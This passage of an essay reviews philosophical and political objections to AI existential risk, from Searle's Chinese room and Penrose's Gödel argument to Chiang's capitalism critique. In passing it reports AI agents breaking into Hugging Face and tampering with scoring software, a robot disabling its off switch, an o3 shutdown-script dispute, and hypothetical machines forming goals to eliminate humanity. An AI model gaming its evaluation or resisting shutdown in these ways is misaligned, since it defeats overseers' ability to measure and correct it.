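The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work entirely in his head, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Some critics think there would then be two minds in one head, only one of which understands Chinese. Others argue that a computer could understand the word if it were in a robot that could see and handle hamburgers. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and a person's answer doesn't predict their view of the risk from AI. Dennett rejected Searle's view of the mind but, like Searle, dismissed the idea of a machine takeover.

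In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) called humans machines of a special biological kind and allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible. He denied only that the right program would be enough to make a machine think.

In the 2014 review, Searle also argued that machine computation is observer-relative, meaning that, like money and marriage, it exists only because people treat something in a certain way. Mountains and molecules are observer-independent, since they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes his example of a pocket calculator. A person who adds 2 and 2 really does add, but a calculator only undergoes electrical changes that people interpret as adding. In Preston's reconstruction, Searle then reasons that computation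 consists of operations on symbols, and that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. Since what a thought is about does not depend on an observer, Searle concludes that computation can never be enough to produce thought.

Searle said that the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor if somebody chose to interpret them that way. Critics such as the philosopher Ned Block replied that a computer differs from a wall however anyone interprets them. For example, a calculator would have shown a different sum if you had pressed 3 instead of 2, and nothing comparable is true of the wall.

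The risk from AI doesn't depend on whether Searle was right that computation is observer-relative. He himself said that the electrical changes in a computer are observer-independent. If those changes open the gates of a dam, the town below floods whether or not anybody interprets them as a computation.

### From no consciousness to no danger

Searle's reasoning about superintelligence can be laid out in five lines:

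1. Computers manipulate symbols, and that isn't enough for consciousness.
2. So a computer is not conscious, however well it performs.
3. Without consciousness there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. A computer could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had real motives.
5. So no computer will set out by itself to destroy us.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the first three lines, but the argument fails at the fourth even if those three are true.

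Searle anticipated this difficulty. He asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answered that "for many purposes it is enough". He wrote that if a computer can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care whether it is conscious. But he made an exception for a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", because its malice would have to be real.

That is true of malice, but malice isn't part of the alignment argument. Steps 2 to 4 require a system that reliably steers towards an outcome its makers didn't intend and adjusts when people get in its way. These are facts about behaviour, like flying an airplane. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this point in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), where he wrote that Searle had the matter backwards, since the danger of AI lies in what it does. Google had worked hard on the safety of its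 self-driving cars without asking whether they were conscious.

In the book under review, Bostrom had also ruled out Searle's reading. According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), he wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning conscious experiences. In a footnote that names Searle, he added that whether a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something) seemed irrelevant to the book. Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

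Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but unrealistic that computers would decide to do so from their own beliefs and desires. The alignment argument concerns a third case, in which people build a system to do one thing and it does another. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012. Nobody programmed its software to ruin the firm, and the software had no desire to, but a fault caused it to make millions of trades in 45 minutes.

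A trading bug is not an agent, however, so Searle could still say that a machine without desires would never make the kind of plan that Bostrom feared. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered this in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog. He accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and puts a "z" (for zombie) in front of every mental word. A chess program then has no desire to win, only a z-desire, meaning whatever inside it makes it play as if it wanted to win. By playing against itself, the program may form a new z-desire that no programmer gave it, for example to have both rooks on the same file in certain positions. Its lack of real desires doesn't stop it from beating its human opponent. Häggström asks why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of humanity in the same way.

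The chess program shows that a system can acquire subgoals without consciousness, but the open world is harder, because the rules are unknown and the consequences of actions are hard to calculate. Whether a system could also acquire subgoals there is a question about capability, which experiments can answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked out for themselves that they should tamper with the scoring software, and observers can see that they did so without deciding whether the agents felt anything.

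Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, summarized Searle's review approvingly in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He reasoned that computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us, because they don't want anything. But a table is safe because it can't do anything. Levine also thought that a computer would have no objection if people changed its instructions to keep themselves in charge. It may well have no feelings about that, but the coffee robot had none either when it disabled its off switch.

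People who took the risk seriously sometimes encouraged the mistaken idea that it depends on machines becoming conscious. When Floridi later dismissed the warnings, a reply in The Next Web (2016) defended Hawking and Gates on the grounds that they feared unknown developments that could lead to "a self-conscious machine". A reader who saw the argument in that form would reasonably think Searle had answered it.

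The objection could still hold if no system can plan, invent and persuade at a superhuman level without being conscious, and computers can't be conscious. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out the first condition. But if that condition is true and computers can be conscious, a machine this capable would have real motives, which is what Searle thought we should fear. Searle believed that computers can't be conscious merely by running programs, but he couldn't claim that superhuman ability requires consciousness. Häggström notes that Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly.

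Searle's view, if correct, would make the worst outcome worse. If computers replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything, whereas conscious machines could at least enjoy the world.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, the mathematician who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes, held that real intelligence requires understanding, that understanding requires consciousness, and that no computer can have either. In a talk published as ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018), he suggested calling the technology "artificial cleverness" instead. Unlike Searle, who began with language, Penrose begins his argument with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

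The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check any proof in them. Gödel showed how to take any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic and construct a statement, G(*F*), that is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. Suppose that *F* is sound, meaning it proves only truths. If *F* proved G(*F*), then G(*F*) would be false, and *F* would not be sound. So *F* doesn't prove G(*F*), and G(*F*) is therefore true. A person who follows this reasoning knows something that *F* can't prove.

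The philosopher John Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. Penrose offered two arguments of his own in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found the second more interesting, though most critics had ignored it. It runs roughly as follows, adapted from the version in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*:

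1. Suppose that some formal system *F* captures all of my reasoning powers.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound. So is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*.
3. I therefore know that G(*F*′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ can't prove G(*F*′).
5. But if *F* captures my reasoning, *F*′ can prove anything I can work out from the assumption that I am *F*. This contradicts lines 3 and 4, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

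A computer follows fixed rules, so Penrose concluded that human understanding must involve something no computer does. He thought this was the physical process by which a quantum system settles into one state, and that tiny tubes inside brain cells might use it.

The standard objection is to line 2 and concerns consistency, the issue that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* puts first among the objections to Lucas. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite. Soundness implies consistency, so anyone who knows that their reasoning is sound also knows that it is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If I am such a system, I can't prove that I am consistent, yet line 2 assumes that I can know it. Penrose needs to show that people have this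 knowledge rather than assume it, because a person who was a machine would lack it.

A person can show only that if *F* is consistent, then G(*F*) is true, and a machine can prove that too. People have good reasons to believe that a small, familiar system is consistent, and programmers can give a machine the same reasons as extra axioms. Nobody has such reasons for a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever work out. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic that seemed sound to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

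Penrose's favourite example has the same limitation. It shows that people can go beyond one formal system, but his argument needs them to go beyond all of them. In the example, you write a whole number using powers of 2, change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. Then you change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and keep going. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. Every such sequence eventually falls to zero, but from 4 the number of steps is more than 120 million digits long, so no computer could check this by carrying them out. The usual axioms of arithmetic aren't enough to prove that every sequence reaches zero, yet a person can understand why it is true. However, the proof that convinces people can be written in set theory, a stronger formal system, and a computer can check it there.

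The argument also has a simpler problem. It requires a sound system, but a system that described a real mathematician would not be sound, because mathematicians make mistakes. A computer doesn't have to be sound either. A language model produces many statements without proving them, as people do, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what a fallible system can guess correctly.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would affect only step 1, capability, because it concerns which truths a machine can come to know, not what goals training produces or whether a system would resist correction. It would affect that step only slightly, since winning a war or designing a virus doesn't require recognizing the Gödel statement of one's own mind. Penrose also weakened the practical side of his claim. He described giving the chess program Fritz a position that it misplayed, and said that a programmer who saw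 what Fritz had missed could add it to the program. People could keep improving a system this way, he said, without it ever understanding anything. If so, there is no obvious limit to how capable such a system could become.

When asked about Hawking's fear of AI at the same event, Penrose answered that AI would become a worry only if people built devices that used the physics he associates with consciousness, and he placed such devices far in the future. Like Searle, he tied danger to consciousness. In *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (Fink, 2020), an interview for The Spectator, he said that his big concern was instead "that people will believe machines actually understand things".

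### Chomsky, Kaku and Floridi on step 1

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the linguist Noam Chomsky brought a related objection to a much larger audience in a New York Times essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", written with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that such programs can describe and predict but can't explain. A program may predict that an apple will fall when you open your hand, but an explanation would say why any such object would fall, and what would happen if things were different. They thought that language models could learn that the Earth is flat as easily as that it is round, because the models have no sense of what is possible and only follow probabilities that change over time.

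The essay is mainly about whether chatbots are a step towards general intelligence, and it denies step 1 for this kind of machine. It allows that machines might one day surpass human minds, but says there is no sign of this yet. It also criticizes ChatGPT as morally indifferent because it would not commit to a view on ethical questions. That criticism offers no reassurance about step 2, since a powerful system would be more dangerous if it really were indifferent to right and wrong.

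Michio Kaku, a physicist known for his popular books and television programmes, made the same denial. He told CNN in August 2023 that chatbots were glorified tape recorders that splice together snippets of what people have written on the web. He thought they couldn't tell true from false. He was talking about the chatbots of the day, so his remark doesn't rule out dangerous machines later. He had earlier suggested putting a chip in robots' brains to shut them off if they began to have murderous thoughts. In proposing this, he accepted that step 1 may come true but assumed that step 4, failed correction, won't.

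Searle's 2014 review also covered a book by Floridi, and took him to believe that machines could think. Floridi replied in a letter that he did not. Digital systems outperform people at more and more tasks, he wrote, "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". The next year, his *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* divided the debate into two churches, "Singularitarians", who fear superintelligence, and "AItheists" such as Searle, who insist that computers can never think. Floridi rejected both. He said that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that concern about superintelligence was laughable. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) repeated the case for general readers in the magazine Aeon, comparing the future of AI to a dark room that people fill with imaginary monsters. Floridi worried instead about the human misuse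 of ordinary technology, along with poverty, war and environmental disaster.

Floridi objects only to step 1. He accepted that if a superintelligence appeared, "we would be in deep trouble", and added that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He compared the two because he thought nobody knew how to begin building true AI, since people understand so little about their own brains. Developers have since built far more capable systems without that understanding, so this argument is now much weaker.

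Floridi's best idea also weakens his case. He insisted that being better at a task is different from being better at thinking, and pointed to the difference between a person and a dishwasher, which cleans dishes without knowing what a dish is. But if machines can do one task after another better than people without thinking, they may eventually do so at research, strategy and persuasion, which is all that Step 1 requires. Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known chatbot competition before July 2018. None did, but he would be unwise to offer a similar bet today.

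### Deutsch on machines that would be people

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, disagreed with Searle and Penrose about computers. His 2012 Aeon essay "Creative Blocks" argued that the laws of physics allow a computer to do anything a brain does, so artificial general intelligence must be possible. But he thought researchers were not getting any closer to it. In his view, people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which they don't derive from data. Einstein, for instance, didn't find relativity by extrapolating from examples. Deutsch thought nobody would be able to program this ability until philosophers understood how it works.

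Deutsch argued that a machine that could create knowledge would be a person, with the same moral standing as any other. It would choose its own problems and criticize its own ideas, including its ideas about what to want. He therefore denied step 1 for ordinary AI systems, because in his view they can't create knowledge, and step 2 for truly general ones, because nobody could fix their goals, either well or badly. A paperclip maximiser that could outthink humanity would also be able to ask why paperclips matter. Deutsch accepted that such a person could do great harm, but thought that this had always been true of clever people and that the contest between good and evil ideas would continue as before, whether humans or machines held them.

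Deutsch's objection is the most interesting of the shorter ones because it attacks the orthogonality thesis directly, and Bostrom had already granted that an agent may change its own final goals. But a mind that can question a goal may still keep it. People can ask why their own survival matters, and very few stop caring about it afterwards. A mind needs some other standard by which to reject a goal, and Deutsch has to assume that the machine's standards would move towards ours as its knowledge grew. Knowledge and morality have often advanced together among humans, but, as with Pinker's point about the Golden Rule, that may be because people need one another's cooperation.

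A digital person would differ from a clever human because somebody could copy it a million times overnight, and the copies could work without sleep and share what they learned. Societies can restrain dangerous geniuses partly because everyone else outnumbers them.

Deutsch has a better point about step 4. If people create minds with their own purposes, confining them and forcing them to obey gives them a legitimate grievance and a reason to rebel. That is a reason to treat such machines well and to hesitate before building them, but it applies only if they are persons in his sense. If the first dangerous systems are merely very good at hacking and planning, offering them rights won't help.

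### Results from 2026

Several of these critics also predicted what machines without understanding could not do, and some of those predictions can now be tested. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics that had definite answers and had not previously appeared in print. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They found that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

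In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

These results show that Kaku's comparison is wrong, because a tape recorder can't play back an answer that nobody has recorded or correct the people who made the recording. The argument by Chomsky and his co-authors is a little stronger, because a correct answer is not the same as an explanation. But the physics problems required the model to work out the consequences of a theory in new cases, which is close to what they said such programs could not do, and a mathematical proof includes reasons as well as a result.

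The proof doesn't refute Penrose's logic, because the Riemann hypothesis is not a Gödel statement about the machine that helps to prove it, and Penrose never denied that computers could find proofs. But it weakens the expectation that went with that logic, that machines were unlikely to surprise us with original insights. Fink saw a sign of this in the failure of chess programs to see certain draws. Since people worked on the proof with AI, someone could reply that they supplied the insights behind it. The physics results are harder to explain that way, because the model found the answers to questions that people wrote.

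Deutsch's objection is the least weakened by these two results. Both were answers to problems that people had posed, and he reserves the word "creative" for a mind that finds its own problems and invents new theories to solve them. A calculation within an existing theory isn't a new theory. If such creativity is beyond today's methods, AI systems may depend on people to choose the direction of research. That would slow some routes to superintelligence, but a system can do great damage while pursuing a problem someone else chose.

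These results don't affect Searle's argument, and no later result could, because the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers by assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a system uses language as well as people do in every situation and still doesn't "really" understand, then real understanding makes no difference that anyone could detect. Searle would say that it makes all the difference to the one who has it, and he may be right. Whether GPT-6 Astra has subjective experience remains an open question, and a score of 49 out of 50 is no evidence either way. Penrose seems to have been less careful to distinguish ability from experience. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* quotes him as saying that AI devices won't be conscious unless they bring new ideas. By that test a new proof would count towards consciousness, though it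 shows only what a system can do.

People's beliefs about machine consciousness could still affect the risk. In a response to Searle in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman thought the greater danger was already present in people's habit of treating computers as if they had beliefs and desires. Penrose said in a 2018 talk that if computers were conscious, you would have to ask one whether it was all right to turn it off. Step 4 depends on people being willing to switch off or retrain a system that misbehaves. They would find that harder if the system seemed to be asking them not to, which it could do without feeling anything.

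## The objection that superintelligence is capitalism's picture of itself

Ted Chiang's best-known objection is mainly about the people who fear AI. In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, he asked why so many people in the technology industry found the story of a runaway AI believable, and concluded that it reminded them of their own companies.

### The strawberry fields

Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with an example that Musk gave Vanity Fair. An AI tasked with picking strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and finally decides that the best way to maximize its output is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. The example is a version of the paperclip maximizer, and Chiang understood that the AI in it has no malice toward anyone.

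He thought most people would find the story absurd, but that technologists didn't because they already knew organizations that behaved this way. Startups try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. In Chiang's view, people accustomed to such methods assume that a superintelligence would use them too. He wrote that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". AlterNet (2017) quoted the phrase within days.

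Chiang argued that the strawberry machine lacks insight. Psychologists use the word for a person's recognition of their own condition, as when someone with a mental illness knows that they are ill. Chiang used it more broadly, for the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could but not do this. Then he realized that corporations have the same defect. The people in charge may have insight, he argued, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and pressures them to let the market decide what counts as good.

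The essay makes a psychological claim, that technologists fear superintelligence because they attribute their own habits to it, and a political claim, that the power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon is the danger that deserves attention. Either could be true without the other, and both could be true even if every step of the alignment argument were sound.

Chiang said little about the steps themselves, and his case against runaway self-improvement came four years later. He noted that AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's best Go player by playing against itself, used methods that were no help in the physical world, and that a robot able to scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. He also argued that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as reasonably imagine it as a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time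 proving theorems.

The mathematician is a poor example. A reader of Alexander's blog pointed out that a system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computing power, and so would have a use for the atoms in people's bodies. This is instrumental convergence, which Chiang didn't discuss.

### Whether the fear is a projection

Pinker had also accused people of projecting, but he blamed evolved male psychology, while Chiang blamed business culture. Alexander (2018) objected to this way of arguing in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. As a psychiatrist, he is reluctant to diagnose projection in anyone he doesn't know very well. He described a patient who says her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides she unconsciously hates them herself, and is then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them.

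The problem with such diagnoses is that anyone can produce a plausible one about anything. Alexander gave the example that physicists invented black holes because star scientists like Einstein suck up the resources that should go to the rest of the university. He also compared Chiang's reasoning to dismissing global warming because Hollywood, whose celebrities campaign about it, has scandals of its own.

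Alexander also disputed Chiang's history. He traced the theory to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He said Chalmers and Hawking took it up before the Silicon Valley tycoons did. If he was right, the habits of startup founders can't explain where the idea came from.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, attributes the spread of the idea of superintelligence to money and access to power. He says effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, supplied both. Bostrom's book also became required reading in Silicon Valley. O'Sullivan's account of how the idea spread doesn't show whether it is correct.

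The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, but it affects how much the belief counts as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and then learn that a certain technologist is afraid of it. If he had an 80% chance of being afraid when the danger was real and a 20% chance when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to 31%. If business habits gave him an 80% chance of being afraid in either case, your estimate should stay at 10%, not fall to zero.

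Chiang's psychological thesis can therefore give readers a reason to discount the testimony of people like Musk and Gates, which helps those who believed in the risk only because famous billionaires did. It doesn't affect reasoning that people can check for themselves, such as Omohundro's argument about the actions that almost any goal gives a system reason to take.

The thesis is still popular. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies it to stories of AI systems that develop a will to survive, grab resources and manipulate people, arguing that these stories reveal more about us than about language models. The dispute over o3 and its shutdown script showed that this is a useful warning about interpretation. But psychology can't explain away the behaviour itself, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened regardless of what the people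 who read the logs feared.

### What corporations show about steps 2 to 4

Alexander agreed with Chiang that corporations and superintelligent machines have something in common. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a future AI might optimize for its own goal just as relentlessly. But he couldn't understand why Chiang found the resemblance reassuring. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that the other kind will never exist.

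Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to examine it. That is a fair description of most of the essay. But Chiang also called superintelligence a "boogeyman", and nothing in his comparison supports that word. If anything, it supports three steps of the alignment argument.

For step 2, corporations are an example of how a system can end up with a goal that nobody would have chosen for it. A company's founders may want to connect friends, but the company funds projects based on revenue. Chiang complained that society had done nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good. If people can't align organizations made of human beings, whose accounts they can audit and whose managers they can question, they have little reason to expect that aligning a neural network will be easy.

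For step 3, companies with very different products have the same reasons to build up cash, buy rivals and lobby against restrictions. Managers don't need to crave power to do any of this, because a company that neglects it may lose to its competitors.

The comparison is most useful at step 4. Alexander wrote that Facebook "knows" that people value meaningful offline relationships, since it consists of people who know it, but has no incentive to act on the knowledge. This undermines Chiang's point about insight. He thought that a truly intelligent machine would question its goal, yet the corporations he described are full of people who can question the corporation's goal, and the corporations still pursue it. Insight changes what a system does only if something in the system rewards acting on it. Like Deutsch's self-questioning paperclip maximiser, the strawberry machine would need another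 standard by which to reject its goal.

O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI in November 2023 shows how correction can fail even when somebody tries it. The company's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, had no formal control over the board but offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman came back, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's talk of saving humanity gave way to profit. Although the episode was not about a dangerous machine, it shows that the authority to shut something down is of little use when too many people depend on it.

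The comparison gives the skeptics some support, but it has limits. The science fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI", and several centuries of them have not ended humanity. Corporations need workers, who can strike or talk to journalists, and customers, who can leave. Courts can fine them or break them up. They also move slowly enough that legislators can sometimes catch up. An AI system that worked much faster and had little need of people would escape most of these restraints, so the record of corporations is only partly reassuring.

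### The nearer danger

Chiang's political thesis was easy to defend in 2017, and his evidence for it did not depend on a forecast. He pointed out that running a business online without Google's services was almost impossible, while Google's DeepMind division was famous for playing Go. He also observed that companies that don't raise consumer prices tend to avoid antitrust scrutiny, however dominant they become.

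But a nearer danger is not necessarily a larger one, and people can work on both. The two dangers also overlap more than they did in 2017, because a few large companies, including Google, now build the most capable AI systems. One reader of Alexander's reply anticipated this. He thought that amoral corporations interested mainly in money were the most likely builders of a runaway AI, and that a less ruthless economy would therefore also make AI safer.

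Chiang mocked the idea of giving AI systems good goals, saying it was more fun to think about than regulating an industry. But if he was right that governments had failed to regulate technology companies, their failure is a reason to expect companies to develop AI carelessly. Carlsmith is pessimistic largely because he expects the same thing.

### From projection to a corporate strategy

Chiang also rejected a more cynical theory, that Google and Facebook were spreading fear of superintelligence to distract people from the sale of users' data to advertisers. If that were true, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang thought the people who were afraid were probably sincere.

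After ChatGPT appeared, more critics argued that talk about AI's future served the companies building it, though they didn't all mean talk of extinction. In *AI Machines Aren't 'Hallucinating'. But Their Makers Are*, the writer Naomi Klein (2023) wrote that the companies' promises that AI would end poverty, cure disease and solve climate change were cover for what might be the largest theft in history, the seizure of human knowledge to train their products. She didn't dismiss the warnings of extinction, and found it chilling that the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers was a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. She thought the utopian promises helped people in the industry justify going to work despite such a risk.

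In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked what he called "A.G.I.-ism", the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and, once made safe, good for everybody. He thought this belief strengthened the idea that markets do everything better than public institutions, though he wrote that supporters of A.G.I.-ism were unaware of the connection. He also left open whether a robot rebellion might be a real threat.

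O'Sullivan went further, calling the shift of attention towards hypothetical catastrophe "neither accidental nor benign". He argued that it helps companies justify enormous valuations, avoid questions about the harm they do now, and present themselves as the only people fit to guard humanity from their own products. The harm he has in mind is to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates, and to the poorly paid people who spend their days looking at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter out such images.

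The argument reached its largest audience in September 2026. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within a week, Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for AI development to slow down. Critics replied almost at once. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of AI catastrophe attract press coverage and impress investors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess whether the executives believed their warnings, but said the warnings were convenient for them either way.

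In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He complained that journalists assumed the people who build the technology must understand its dangers best. In his view, Silicon Valley had promoted a myth of brilliant men creating things ordinary people could not understand, and had done it so well that it now seemed to believe the myth.

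Ball's complaint about journalists is reasonable, because skill at training a model doesn't make anyone an authority on the future of humanity. But his claim about where the story came from doesn't fit his own history of it, which names Bostrom, Hawking and the leaders of MIRI as earlier sources of the warning. None of them ran an AI company. If the industry sincerely believes the story, his charge is much closer to Chiang's psychological thesis than to an accusation of deliberate deception.

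### Which motives can be checked

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published a week after Ball's article, Alexander listed three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: raising their share prices by making the product sound powerful, distracting people from present harms, and getting rules that shut out competitors. He called all three explanations "clearly false".

His best evidence is that Amodei and Altman were discussing the risk before they had a product to sell, so neither can have invented the fear to sell one. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organizations could cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's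 founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Alexander also pointed to people with no such product. He cited the surveyed researchers, most of whom were academics, as well as Bengio, who turned to campaigning in 2023, and Hinton, who left Google that year to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company but says he isn't worried.

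Ball (2026) held in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. If so, readers should discount LeCun as well as Amodei, leaving independent researchers such as Bengio.

All this shows that the fear predates the companies and extends beyond them, and that some executives sincerely hold it. They may still exaggerate it or voice it when doing so is convenient. Alexander's own article includes an example of mixed motives at OpenAI. In 2017, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how the plan would help OpenAI raise money and win.

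If the claim about share prices is right, the companies with the most to gain should give the loudest warnings. For years most of them did the opposite. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea was overhyped. Altman played down extinction in 2023, as OpenAI was becoming one of the most valuable startups in the world. Lennard conceded that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026, though prices move for many reasons and a few days prove little. The theory fits young companies better, since a frightening mission may have helped OpenAI attract staff and donors before it had anything to sell.

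Investor documents offer another check. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that Anthropic's October filing to sell shares gave a different message from the company's other rhetoric. Such a comparison can expose a company that tells each audience what that audience wants to hear, but it is less useful for measuring sincerity, because lawyers make companies list every risk they can think of in these filings.

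The evidence on distraction is mixed. O'Sullivan observes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain created a taskforce for extreme risks. Both choices affected where governments directed their effort. He also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms as well as future ones. If the executives meant to distract the public in September 2026, they had little success, since Lennard herself describes growing opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. Klein's essay shows that one person can care about both present and future harms.

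Regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules or regulators meant to restrain them, is the most serious of the three charges. It has happened often. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the American board that oversaw airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance carrier. Expensive rules favor large companies. A rule that costs every AI developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but would bankrupt a startup that earns $20 million.

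California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, tested the charge. Many opponents called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the big companies. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, according to *SB 1047*, an account on Alexander's blog. Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic eventually did too, after lawmakers had considered its suggestions. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most startups would have been exempt. The big companies' opposition is strong evidence that they were not trying to get that law passed, but weaker evidence about what they would do with rules they had drafted themselves.

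That possibility worries critics who disagree about nearly everything else. The antitrust writer Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, saw the more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought AI needed regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. On the libertarian side, Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence, whatever the motives behind it, is concentrating AI in fewer hands and making it less transparent.

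People can judge these concerns without knowing an executive's motives. They can look at who enforces a proposed rule, whether outsiders can inspect the evidence, and whether a new company could afford to comply. AI safety proponents have as much reason to check these things as Chiang does. If the warnings are true, a company that writes its own rules controls one of the main means of correction in step 4, and its leaders' sincere fear won't protect anyone if the company still rewards them for moving fast.

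## Dennett and Lanier on counterfeit people and manipulation

Dennett and Lanier both rejected the idea of a machine takeover, but each saw a different danger in AI. Dennett came to believe that AI systems posing as people could destroy civilization. Lanier thinks people could drive themselves to extinction by misunderstanding their own software.

### Dennett's view before ChatGPT

In his answer to Edge's 2015 question, Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend because it combines a little scientific plausibility with a frightening ending. He accepted that it was possible in principle but complained that it distracted people from the nearer danger that they would give machines authority far beyond their competence, even though the machines had no understanding.

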